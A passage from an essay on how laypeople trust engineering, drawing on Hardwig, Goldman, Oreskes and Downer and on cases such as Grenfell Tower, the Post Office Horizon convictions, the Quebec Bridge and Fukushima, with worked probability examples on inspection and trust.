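There is better evidence about building. *Reversal of the Levee Effect towards Sustainable Floodplain Management* (Meng Ding, Peirong Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared urban growth in the United States before and after levees were built. Growth sped up by about 60 per cent on the land behind them, roughly twice the acceleration in the surrounding counties. Part of the difference may arise because towns have more reason to build levees where they already expect to grow. The comparison with surrounding counties only partly accounts for this.

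The boundary of a mapped floodplain may have a similar effect even without a levee. Georgina Sanchez and colleagues, in *The Safe Development Paradox of the United States Regulatory Floodplain* (2024), found that new building clusters just outside the official 100-year floodplain, with up to 24 per cent of development within 250 metres of it. The boundary can't explain all of this, because people like living near water and towns grew up beside rivers long before anybody mapped floods. But floods can extend past the boundary, and owners just beyond it are exempt from both the building rules and the compulsory insurance.

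### Success that people study

A record of success doesn't always make people careless. Roebling's bridges did well partly because he kept asking how other people's had failed. In the 1990s cable-stayed bridges were growing longer and slimmer, much as suspension bridges had before Tacoma, and their cables began to shake in the wind. On China's Dongting Lake Bridge, the cables swung by as much as four feet. This time engineers acted on the warnings and fitted dampers, which may be one reason Petroski's prediction failed. Petroski was only partly reassured, because he worried that designers who had seen the dampers work so well would now expect to fix any new problem after a bridge was finished.

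Organisations can also learn from successes that were nearly failures, if somebody reports them. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations, because they would otherwise report far fewer.

Even airlines learn selectively from near misses. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger, although some of those could also have ended in disaster. This fits experiments that Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published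 in 2012, in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster avoided took fewer.

The same near miss can therefore make an organisation either safer or more careless, depending on how people describe it. If a lift's main brake slips and the backup brake holds, a maintenance firm could record that the backup brake caught the lift, which treats the event as a success. Its log should instead say that the main brake slipped and that one more fault would have dropped the lift.

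The public has no log to read, so it is harder to keep them aware of the danger. Along the River Elbe in Germany, marks on old buildings show how high past floods came. New estates have no such marks, so Ludy and Kondolf suggest posting the depth the water would reach if the levee failed. California now sends a yearly flood warning to homes behind state and federal levees, but buyers receive their first one only after buying the house.

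## What stands in for checking the engineering oneself

Someone who buys a house behind a levee can't test the embankment, but assumes that the engineer who certified it, or a colleague, would have objected if it were too weak. The sixth premise of the everyday argument is the same assumption about engineering in general, that competent people would notice and act if the record were too short, the comparison false or the upkeep neglected. Laypeople depend heavily on this premise but can seldom test it, because most of what those people notice and do happens out of their sight.

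### Believing that somebody else has good reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a layperson in the buyer's position, who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim. The layperson has not investigated the claim, may lack the training or talent to do so, and might not follow the expert's reasons even if the expert explained them. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and would become more irrational as the society learned more.

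Hardwig thinks that anyone who applied Kant's advice to think for oneself to every question would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Even in their own fields, experts have to rely on others. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. The engineers who design an airliner depend on one another in the same way.

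Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. A driver may rely on the council, the council on its chief engineer, and the chief engineer on an inspection report. The report depends on someone having gone under the deck with a torch and a hammer. If nobody did, the bridge has not been inspected, however sensibly everyone else behaved.

He also holds that B has no evidence about the bridge, only evidence that A knows the subject. That seems too strong. If inspectors usually catch bad bridges, their approval is evidence that a bridge is good, much as a normal thermometer reading is evidence that someone has no fever. But this is true only if an inspector has actually examined the bridge, so the point about the chain still holds.

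A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in experts as blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman disagrees in *Experts* (2001), where he lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other.

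The experts' own arguments are the hardest to use, because a novice usually can't tell whether the technical statements in them are true. But a novice who watches a debate may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a polished speaker, such as a coached witness, can give the same impression without knowing more.

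Agreement among experts seems more promising, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose that one bridge in ten is unsound, and that an inspector passes 95 per cent of sound bridges and 20 per cent of unsound ones. When the inspector passes a bridge, the chance that it is unsound drops from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If a second, equally accurate inspector also passes it, the chance drops to about 0.5 per cent if the two inspectors' errors are independent, but stays at 2.3 per cent if the second merely copies the first's verdict.

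| What the second inspector does | Chance of passing a sound bridge that the first has passed | Chance of passing an unsound bridge that the first has passed | Chance that the bridge is unsound after both pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the first inspector wrote | 100% | 100% | 2.3% |
| Repeats the same test and tends to miss the same cracks | 95% | 70% | 1.7% |
| Examines the bridge separately by another method | 95% | 20% | 0.5% |

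Goldman proves the general rule behind the table. One expert's agreement with another adds no evidence if the first would be just as likely to agree when the second is wrong as when the second is right. This remains true even if a thousand more experts agree in the same way. Goldman compares such experts to a guru's followers. Agreement counts only if the person agreeing would sometimes have caught the mistake.

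The novice can also look at credentials. Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, because established members of the field award it to people who have mastered their methods and accept their basic facts. If the field shares a false belief, its examiners will reward that belief. For example, a structural engineer who qualified in California in 1990 would probably have learned that welded steel frames bend in an earthquake without breaking.

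Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests is less useful when the same bias affects a whole field, because the novice has no unbiased expert to compare with the others.

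Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence for whether to trust them, because claims that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to judge later. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see whether it happens. Anyone can also see whether a new bridge carries its first lorries. But passengers can't check within their lifetimes whether an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours.

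Unlike Goldman's novice, people who use bridges and cars usually don't know who the experts are. They hear no debate between experts unless there is a public inquiry after a disaster. They don't know how many engineers checked the design, or whether the second engineer did more than read the first one's report. Without names, they can look up only the record of the whole field, not that of any one engineer.

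Interests are still useful to consider, because a user can often work out who gains from a favourable result. Credentials are still useful too, but mostly in the form of institutions vouching for the engineer or the product. An institution deserves trust only to the extent that it would have refused to vouch for bad engineering.

### Five institutions that vouch for engineering

A licence can stand in for checking the engineering only if it shows that its holder is still competent at the work in hand, so the licensing body must take licences away from people who aren't. Nickel notes that a main purpose of professional titles is to give strangers a ready reason for trust. Nearly all engineering codes of ethics also commit members to avoid harming the public and to keep their knowledge up to date. But many engineers have no licence. In Britain anyone may call themselves an engineer, although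 "Chartered Engineer" is a protected title, and most American states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from licensing.

Licences also test individuals, and the weakness may lie elsewhere. Theodore Cooper, the designer at Quebec, was among the most eminent bridge engineers in America and would have passed any examination of his day. A code of conduct can give an engineer grounds to object, as Roger Boisjoly did before the Challenger launch, but it can't make managers listen. *Engineering and Erosion of Trust*, a 1987 article in an American civil engineering journal, argues that respect for individual professionals depends on how well their discipline builds up its knowledge, and that doing this poorly makes the whole profession less trustworthy.

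A design standard depends on the evidence behind it and has to be revised as engineers learn more. Standards also involve more judgment than a reader might expect from their exact figures. Before the FAA approves a jet engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots, aiming at its most vulnerable point. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes the argument over that speed. Airliners may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so critics wanted a faster bird. The FAA replied that at higher speeds the blade takes a smaller slice of the bird, which makes the test easier. The pilots' association doubted that anyone had proved this. A passenger who hears that an engine meets the standard won't know that experts disagreed about whether the test was hard enough.

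Independent certification can stand in for checking the engineering oneself only if it applies to the product as sold and the certifier is able to recognise a fault and free to report it. These last two requirements conflict, because the people who understand a complex product best usually work for its manufacturer. The FAA therefore deputises the manufacturer's engineers, typically after 15 to 20 years in the job, to oversee tests and calculations on its behalf. According to Downer, the FAA had about three such deputies for each member of its certification staff in 1980 and eleven in 1992. When Boeing developed the flight management system for the 747-400, an FAA review found that the agency's staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute much to the testing requirements. An FAA official told a safety conference in 1990 that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of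 aviation safety".

Downer concludes that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft themselves. This has some merit, since experienced engineers are good at telling which of their colleagues are competent. But it means that an aircraft's certificate is partly a judgment about its makers. The FAA also depends on what those makers tell it, which was one of the weaknesses in the approval of the 737 MAX.

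Legal liability protects the public if a dangerous shortcut costs the person who takes it more than it saves. This often works for common failures, but less well for rare ones. Suppose that skipping an inspection saves a bridge's owner £20,000 a year and raises the yearly chance of a collapse that would cost the owner £50 million by 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of skipping it is only £5,000 a year, so an owner who cared only about money would skip it.

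Defects can also stay hidden until it is too late to sue. In England, people whose new homes were unfit to live in used to have six years to bring a claim under the Defective Premises Act. The Building Safety Act 2022 raised this to 15 years for work completed after the change and 30 years for work completed before it. Confidential settlements can hide a fault from future victims too.

Public accident investigators need to publish what they find and to be independent of both firms and regulators, because the regulator may be partly to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board has no safety rules of its own to defend, so its report on the missing bolts on the 737 MAX 9 could criticise both Boeing and the FAA. Laypeople can at least read such reports. But an investigation starts only after something has gone wrong, and governments investigate air crashes far more consistently than building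 failures.

### Criticism that outsiders can join

In *Why Trust Science?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives a reason for trusting scientists that doesn't require each of them to be honest or clever. They study the natural and social world closely over long periods, and they have organised ways of criticising one another. Reviewers examine a paper before a journal publishes it, colleagues question it at conferences, and other scientists find its mistakes when they try to build on it. She argues that these practices keep any one person's biases from deciding the result, and that they work better when the critics are varied.

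She introduces the argument by comparing scientists with plumbers, whom people trust because they have training and a licence and generally do the job. People often make a very similar argument about bridges. This reasoning works for plumbing because a customer can see a leak, but the residents of a tower block can't see how its walls would behave in a fire.

Oreskes's account fits the parts of engineering that are open to outside criticism, such as published research and accident reports. It fits badly when a manufacturer owns the evidence. Scientists can withhold unwelcome results too, but a company can often file away a test result it dislikes, adjust the product and test again. Suppose a wall panel has a 1 in 5 chance of passing a fire test. If the company tests it five times, the chance of at least one pass is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5). Customers who see only the pass will think the panel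 much safer than it is.

Oreskes recommends examining research more closely when an interested party paid for it, for instance by sending it to an extra reviewer. Outsiders can't do this if nobody outside the company knows the research exists. Companies have good reasons to keep a recipe secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how badly a product burned.

### The certainty trough

People who pass on technical findings often leave out the doubts. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) uses the history of missile testing, and the political disputes over what the tests showed, to examine how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate and how anyone could know that they had. The people who produced the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than the people who used them. Opponents of the missile programme, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the least sure.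 In the 1964 presidential campaign, Barry Goldwater made the supposed unreliability of missiles an issue.

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that it is too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident in it. He cites several pieces of research suggesting that uncertainty is fairly high among the people who do the work, lower among committed users and higher again among opponents. Feynman's shuttle estimates also fit this pattern, since NASA's managers were far more confident than its working engineers.

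A university reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the curve's horizontal axis mixes how close people are to the work with where they stand politically. Goldwater was further from the missiles than an air force planner, but he also wanted something different. This is a fair criticism of the right-hand end of the curve.

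The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the left-hand end of the certainty trough in 2005, after years of fieldwork among American climate scientists. She found that the people who built climate models could be too attached to them to see their faults, and that some scientists who worked with observations were better placed to judge the models. People who work closely with a technology learn its weak points, but they can also become loyal to it.

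MacKenzie's pattern still matters to laypeople because most of what they hear comes from the confident middle group, such as ministers, company spokespeople and sales staff. Knowing what the people who ran the tests think would help them more.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and climbed its new cladding. Seventy-two people died. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, explains how combustible materials ended up on the walls with apparently good evidence that they were safe.

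The outer panels consisted of two thin sheets of aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into box shapes called cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, had both versions tested, and the cassettes did much worse. The inquiry found that from 2005 until after the fire, Arconic deliberately hid the extent of this danger from the market, a finding the company rejects. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a body that certifies building products, issued a certificate that didn't distinguish between the two versions and gave the panels a better fire rating than the cassettes deserved.

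Celotex made most of the insulation behind them. A wall containing it failed a large fire test in early 2014. Celotex tried again in May with fire-resisting boards hidden at critical points in the wall, and it passed. The test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, were complicit. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, had relied for years on a 2005 test of a wall unlike those its customers were building, even after changing the product.

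The inquiry blamed the manufacturers for systematic dishonesty and explained why the dishonesty worked. It found the Board of Agrément incompetent and too willing to accommodate the manufacturers, who were its paying customers. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks certifiers like the Board, had relied too much on their candour. The architect, the main contractor, the cladding contractor and the fire consultant each assumed that the fire safety of the walls was mainly somebody else's responsibility, and the local council's building inspectors didn't catch the mistake.

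Before the fire, a landlord could have shown a worried resident a certificate, a fire rating and a successful test. For the panels, Hardwig's chain led from all three back to tests of a different version, even though the three together looked like several experts agreeing.

Some competent people had noticed the danger. In a government-funded test in 2001, panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but the results stayed confidential and officials did not tighten the rules. After a fire at another London block killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked the government to review its fire safety guidance for buildings, but it had not finished the review when Grenfell burned. The sixth premise did not hold here, because it requires people to act on a danger as well as notice it.

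### The Post Office and its computer

Horizon was an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu ran for Britain's Post Office. From 1999 it recorded the takings of thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to cover it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

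Until 2000, an English prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, called this rule impractical, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the rule, which left the courts with an older presumption that machines are in working order unless there is evidence that they aren't. Judges had applied this presumption to devices such as traffic lights.

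Faults in an accounting network are harder to notice than faults in a traffic light, because they may affect only a few branches in unusual circumstances, and the result looks like any other wrong total. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. That autumn, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had been discussing a fault in the Post Office's accounting network that gave dozens of branches wrong figures, but nobody told her lawyers.

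Because of the presumption, defendants who challenged Horizon had to produce evidence that it was faulty, but Fujitsu held the log of known errors and the Post Office didn't disclose it to them. Many also recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else was having trouble. If the subpostmasters had been able to compare notes, as townspeople can about a bad product, they would have suspected the computer much sooner. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009.

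Even a very reliable system would not have justified the convictions. If, in one year, subpostmasters stole money at 10 of 10,000 branches and software errors created false shortfalls at another 10, the system would be right about 99.9 per cent of branches, but half of the subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls would be innocent. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, so the relevant figure is how often the system is right about those.

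In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled in a civil case brought by subpostmasters that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest.

The presumption was still the law in England and Wales at the start of 2026, after the convictions had been overturned. A defendant who suspects a program must therefore raise some evidence against it before the prosecution has to prove that it works. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 on whether to change the presumption, but was wary of making prosecutors prove the reliability of routine items such as text messages. Ladkin and Littlewood, whose writing on software testing is discussed above, were among a group of lawyers and computer scientists who proposed an alternative in 2020,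 under which anyone relying on a computer system in court would begin by disclosing its record of known faults. That seems a modest requirement, because well-run systems already have such a record.

### Who checks the checkers?

The Accreditation Service was supposed to check the Board of Agrément, and it failed. One could conclude that every checker needs another checker, and that the series either never ends or stops at someone people have to trust. If so, the sixth premise would be faith after all.

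A checker can be useful without being beyond doubt. The inspector at the bottom of the table misses a fifth of the unsound bridges and still cuts the remaining risk by nearly four-fifths. The objection is right that another layer of checking may add nothing, as with the inspector who signs a colleague's report. An added layer is useful if the checker would sometimes catch mistakes that the people below had missed, and others can examine the conditions this depends on.

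Checkers need access to the thing itself or to the raw records, including failed tests. The British Board of Agrément, for example, did not have Arconic's full test results. Checkers also need the skill to understand the evidence, and it helps if they use a different method, since two people who run the same test tend to miss the same faults. They should also lose nothing by refusing approval. Who pays them matters a lot, because a certifier whose customers can go elsewhere has a reason to be lenient.

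Someone must also be able to find out how often the checkers are wrong. This requires only some cases where the answer is already known, not a higher authority. In a study the US Federal Highway Administration published in 2001, 49 bridge inspectors from state agencies examined the same bridges. Between them, they typically gave each part four or five different ratings on a ten-point scale, and only about 4 per cent of their weld inspections correctly identified cracks. The researchers could measure the accuracy of the weld inspections because they already knew the condition of the welds. The result is worrying for anyone who relies on visual inspection of welds, but it is the kind of evidence that the objection says nobody can have.

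Checkers can also check one another. An insurer loses money if a certifier is lax, a rival manufacturer gains by exposing a bad test, and a journalist gets a story. Opponents like those at the far end of MacKenzie's curve can be unfair, but they have a reason to look for errors that supporters would rather not find. All of these checkers need to see the evidence. In 2009, Computer Weekly could print what subpostmasters told it, but it could not read Fujitsu's error log.

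Laypeople can't judge a fire test, but they can ask a certifier how many products it rejected last year and whether it publishes the failures. If it has never rejected a product, its approval gives little assurance. The certifier might explain that manufacturers withdraw weak products before it has to reject them, but then it should be able to say how many they withdrew.

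## How failures change trust, and when they do not

A failure can reveal a fault that every checker missed. If public trust followed the evidence, a collapse would lower trust only in what it was evidence against, such as one company or a whole method of design. In practice, people often blame too much or too little, and sometimes they stop trusting things that were safe all along.

### Who took the blame for the Quebec Bridge

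The usual example of a failure that hurt a whole profession is the Quebec Bridge, which fell on 29 August 1907. Nickel quotes the claim that the collapse struck "a serious blow" to public confidence in engineers, but that claim comes from a 1993 article. Nobody was polling the public in 1907, so the evidence from the time is mostly what engineers and journalists wrote.

The collapse of the Quebec Bridge killed 74 of the 85 people working on it, including 33 Mohawk ironworkers, according to ENR, an engineering magazine. *The Lesson of the Quebec Bridge* (Lockett, 1987) reconstructs the collapse from the official inquiry. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and allowed higher stresses in the steel than normal. The Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the bridge, guessed its weight at the start and never corrected the guess.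 The real weight was 29 per cent higher. Cooper learned of this in February 1906, after Phoenix had made much of the steel. He estimated that the extra weight would raise the stresses by 7 to 10 per cent, and let the work go on.

In August 1907 one of the main members supporting the Quebec Bridge bent, and in about a week the bend grew from three-quarters of an inch to two and a quarter. The inspector E. R. Kinloch, who had no engineering degree, was sure it was getting worse. The Phoenix Bridge Company's engineer on the site, A. H. Birks, who later died in the collapse, insisted that the steel must have been bent before it arrived, because by his calculations the load was still far below what it could bear.

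The government appointed a commission of inquiry within two days of the Quebec Bridge collapse. The commission blamed Cooper and Phoenix's design engineer, P. L. Szlapka, but it also admitted that engineers had no agreed theory for the light steel bracing that had given way, and it declined to say how strong the bracing should have been. The collapse therefore gave people reason to doubt some of the profession's knowledge as well as the two engineers.

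Contemporaries disagreed about how widely to spread the blame. The British journal *Engineering* criticised American bridge builders for substituting formulas for judgment. A letter in *The Canadian Engineer* blamed "the Yankee" and wanted Canadians to design the next bridge. Scientific American's *Light on the Quebec Bridge Disaster* called Cooper's testimony "very disquieting", but also pointed to the shortage of money and the lack of a chief engineer on site with the power to stop work. The American *Engineering News* took the broadest view, saying the whole profession needed a "lesson of humility".

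Canada then built another cantilever bridge with the same 1,800-foot span. The government appointed a board of engineers to design it, and *Engineering News*, quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, expected the board to face unusually strict scrutiny. The new bridge's main compression members contained 2.3 times as much steel as the old ones. In 1916 part of the hoisting gear broke and the central span fell into the river, killing 13 people, according to Brady's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*. Engineers replaced the span and finished the bridge in 1917. Whatever the public felt, the people in charge responded much as the evidence suggested they should, by continuing to trust the cantilever but not the old calculations for its compression members.

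### Genoa and Volkswagen

Nickel thinks that the targets of blame have changed since then. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In August 2018 a motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed, killing 43 people. In both cases, he suggests, people came to distrust the company and its government overseers as well as, or instead of, the engineers. He thinks this is because responsibility has spread. Governments have taken on managing technological risk, and since about 1980 they have handed part of that job to companies and auditors.

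This is plausible, but Nickel has no survey evidence for it, and the Quebec collapse also led people to criticise the bridge company and its poor organisation. It is more useful to ask whether the blame was accurate.

Volkswagen's engineers and managers cheated, so it was right to distrust the company. But road tests found that many other makers' diesels also polluted far more in traffic than in the laboratory, so someone who replaced a Volkswagen with another diesel might not have ended up with a cleaner car. At Genoa, the company that ran the motorway was responsible for maintaining the bridge. But the bridge's steel cables were encased in concrete, which made rust hard for inspectors to see, and the same designer had built other bridges that way. Changing the operator would not have made the cables in those bridges easier to inspect.

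### How experts explained Fukushima

When people blame a failure on a particular firm or plant, they can go on trusting a field's general claims even if the failure is evidence against them. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) examines this response to the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Before the accident, an often quoted estimate was one severe accident per 100,000 years of operation for each reactor. By the time of the accident, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least three severe accidents in that time (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima counted as one accident) would have been about 1 in 2,200. Downer accepts that unlikely accidents can happen even when a calculation is correct, but thinks a run of accidents this unlikely should make people doubt the calculation.

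He found four arguments that protected it. One is that nothing really failed. The tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had been told to plan for, and the American Nuclear Society said that Fukushima could be considered a "success" given the scale of the disaster. This is a fair defence of the engineers who built to the specification, but not of the people who wrote it, since predicting the worst flood is part of assessing the risk.

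The Fukushima reactors were an American design that 23 plants in the United States still used and that regulators in several countries had approved. This weakens the argument that the disaster has little to do with reactors elsewhere because the plant was old or Japanese regulators were unusually lax. According to The Ferret, an investigative news site, British officials emailed nuclear companies two days after the disaster began, and one civil servant wrote that the government needed to present the events as part of the safety processes of a "1960's reactor". Nuclear experts had used this argument before. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency called a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible" in reactors of the type used at Chernobyl. Three years later, after Chernobyl, Western officials called it a Soviet accident.

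People also blamed rule-breaking. The Japanese parliament's inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made, and there was good evidence that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had concealed safety breaches for years. Downer agrees that misconduct played a part. But people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, so a risk assessment that assumes they never will is wrong, just like one that underestimates earthquakes.

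The remaining argument is that experts have found and corrected the mistakes. They probably have corrected many, but nobody can show that none are left. Wider safety margins may not help either against a danger that nobody has considered, as the Comet's designers found.

Downer's criticisms are strong, but he gives too little credit to the argument from misconduct. Onagawa, another Japanese nuclear station, was closer to the earthquake and survived a tsunami about as high, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach Fukushima, and the company did not act on the result in time. A better-run company under the same regulator could therefore have avoided this accident. That is a good reason to blame TEPCO in particular, but it is little evidence of what might go wrong at Onagawa.

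Blaming a failure on something unusual about the case is correct when that difference caused the failure and is absent from the cases people continue to trust. Someone has to check that it is absent. If the explanation is that TEPCO ignored a warning, other operators should search their own files for ignored warnings. If the explanation is that the plant was old, regulators should look at their other old plants. The explanation is also more credible if somebody pointed out the difference before the accident, because almost any accident has some unusual feature that people can blame afterwards. At Grenfell Tower, blaming the manufacturers' dishonesty was right but not enough, because the certifiers who had failed to catch it were still approving other products.

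Protecting the public's trust can also make the technology less safe. Japan's trade minister told an inquiry in 2012 that the nuclear regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because adopting them "would undermine public trust". Downer does not attribute all of this to lying, and in a later paper recommends tempering accusations of deception with an understanding of how ambiguous technical knowledge is.

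He also says that Fukushima did little to undermine public faith in nuclear risk calculations outside a few countries such as Japan and Germany. His evidence is mainly about what governments did. The number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 by early 2012. This is weak evidence about the public, because governments can build reactors that their voters dislike. Some opinion polls showed support falling in Britain and elsewhere after the accident, but in Gallup's American polls 57 per cent favoured nuclear power both just before Fukushima and a year later. American support then fell to 44 per cent in 2016, when fuel was cheap, and was back to 61 per cent by 2025. At least in the United States, opinion seems to have depended on something other than the accident.

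### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that a single mishap or mistake can destroy trust that took years to build. He called this the asymmetry principle, and it is one of the best-known claims in research on risk, though Fukushima might suggest that trust is hard to destroy.

*Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic 1998) documents a survey that asked 103 students to imagine 45 pieces of news about the managers of a nuclear power plant and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust. Some items came in pairs, such as the news that the plant kept good records and the news that it kept poor ones. The bad news lowered trust more than the good news raised it. Slovic thought this was partly because bad news usually concerns a definite event, while a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event.

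The students in Slovic's survey may have been reasonable, because evidence can justify losing trust faster than gaining it. Suppose that 90 per cent of well-run plants keep good records, and so do 50 per cent of badly run ones. News of good records then multiplies the odds that a plant is well run by 1.8, while news of poor records divides them by 5. The bad news is stronger evidence because many badly run plants also keep good records. A failure is also much stronger evidence than a success when failures are rare. If a product might fail either once in 100,000 uses or once in a million, a single failure shifts the odds towards the worse figure as much as about 256,000 successes shift them back. The survey cannot show whether the students overreacted, because there was no correct answer to compare their responses with.

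Later studies have mostly found the same asymmetry, but suggest that it depends on what people already believed. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events affected their trust more than positive ones did. Some of this effect may come from people's tendency to accept news that fits their opinions, since many British people already disliked the technology. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, also found that people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry.

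White and Eiser (2005) went back to Slovic's data and separated general policies from single events. They expected the asymmetry to be weaker for policies than for events, and weaker for the drug industry than for nuclear power. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006), Eiser and White report that news of a policy, good or bad, affects trust more than news of one event. This makes sense because a policy governs many future actions. Telling people that a plant now publishes every fault might therefore increase trust more than telling them about another safe year.

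One study compared different ways of being right and wrong about a danger, and found that one type of mistake raised trust. Most obviously, this could happen with a false alarm. An inspector who closes a sound bridge has made an error, but has also shown a willingness to close bridges. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) surveyed 393 student nurses and found results consistent with the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain. They also found that being open about risks at work was important for building trust.

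Prior beliefs help to explain how trust can be both fragile and hard to shift. Someone who already distrusts nuclear power will probably treat an accident as typical, while someone who trusts it will look for what was unusual about the plant. Almost everybody trusts bridges, so most people would probably treat a collapse as an exception. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they mostly asked about disputed technologies and imaginary news. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, which uses Fukushima as a case study, Bearth and Siegrist object to treating low public trust as a deficit that experts need to repair. Their objection is reasonable, since lower trust is sometimes the right response.

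### Flying after the crashes

In late January 2024, about three weeks after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9, the Associated Press and the polling organisation NORC found that 71 per cent of Americans thought air travel was very or somewhat safe and 12 per cent thought it unsafe. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In February 2025, 64 per cent thought air travel was safe and about 20 per cent thought it unsafe.

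Each poll included roughly 1,100 people, so the seven-point drop is probably real, but it is modest for a month in which the crash dominated the news. The result of the first poll may already have been lower than usual because of the panel.

The accident rates had worsened too. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident and 72 deaths on board worldwide in 2023, an exceptionally good year. In 2024 it counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths in 40.6 million flights, or one fatal accident for every 5.8 million flights. So people who felt a little less safe in early 2025 were right about the direction of change.

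People polled after the collision near Washington may still have misjudged the size of the risk. The collision killed 60 airline passengers, and American airlines carry nearly a billion passengers a year. If every year had a crash like that one, the chance of dying would be about 1 in 16 million per boarding, close to the worldwide figure of 1 in 13.7 million for 2018 to 2022. At that rate, someone who flew every day could expect to wait more than 40,000 years for a fatal crash. The polls can't show how many people were seriously mistaken, because "somewhat unsafe" could mean almost any probability. The questions also covered air travel as a whole, so a respondent worried about crowded airspace near Washington and one worried about Boeing's factories would have given the same answer.

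### Reactors, dams and coal

Trusting a technology too little is as much an error as trusting it too much, and can be as deadly if people turn to something more dangerous instead. Electricity is the most discussed example. The table shows estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution by Our World in Data, a research website, alongside results from a 2011 Ipsos poll in 24 countries. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

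| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Share of people who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 48% |
| Gas | 2.8 | 80% |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | 91% |
| Wind | 0.04 | 93% |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 38% |
| Solar | 0.02 | 97% |

Ipsos polled people within weeks of Fukushima, when nuclear power was at its least popular. Coal was more popular than nuclear power, although it had killed about 800 times as many people per unit of electricity. Most of coal's victims die from air pollution, a few at a time, in hospitals far from the power station, so newspapers cannot report their deaths as a single disaster.

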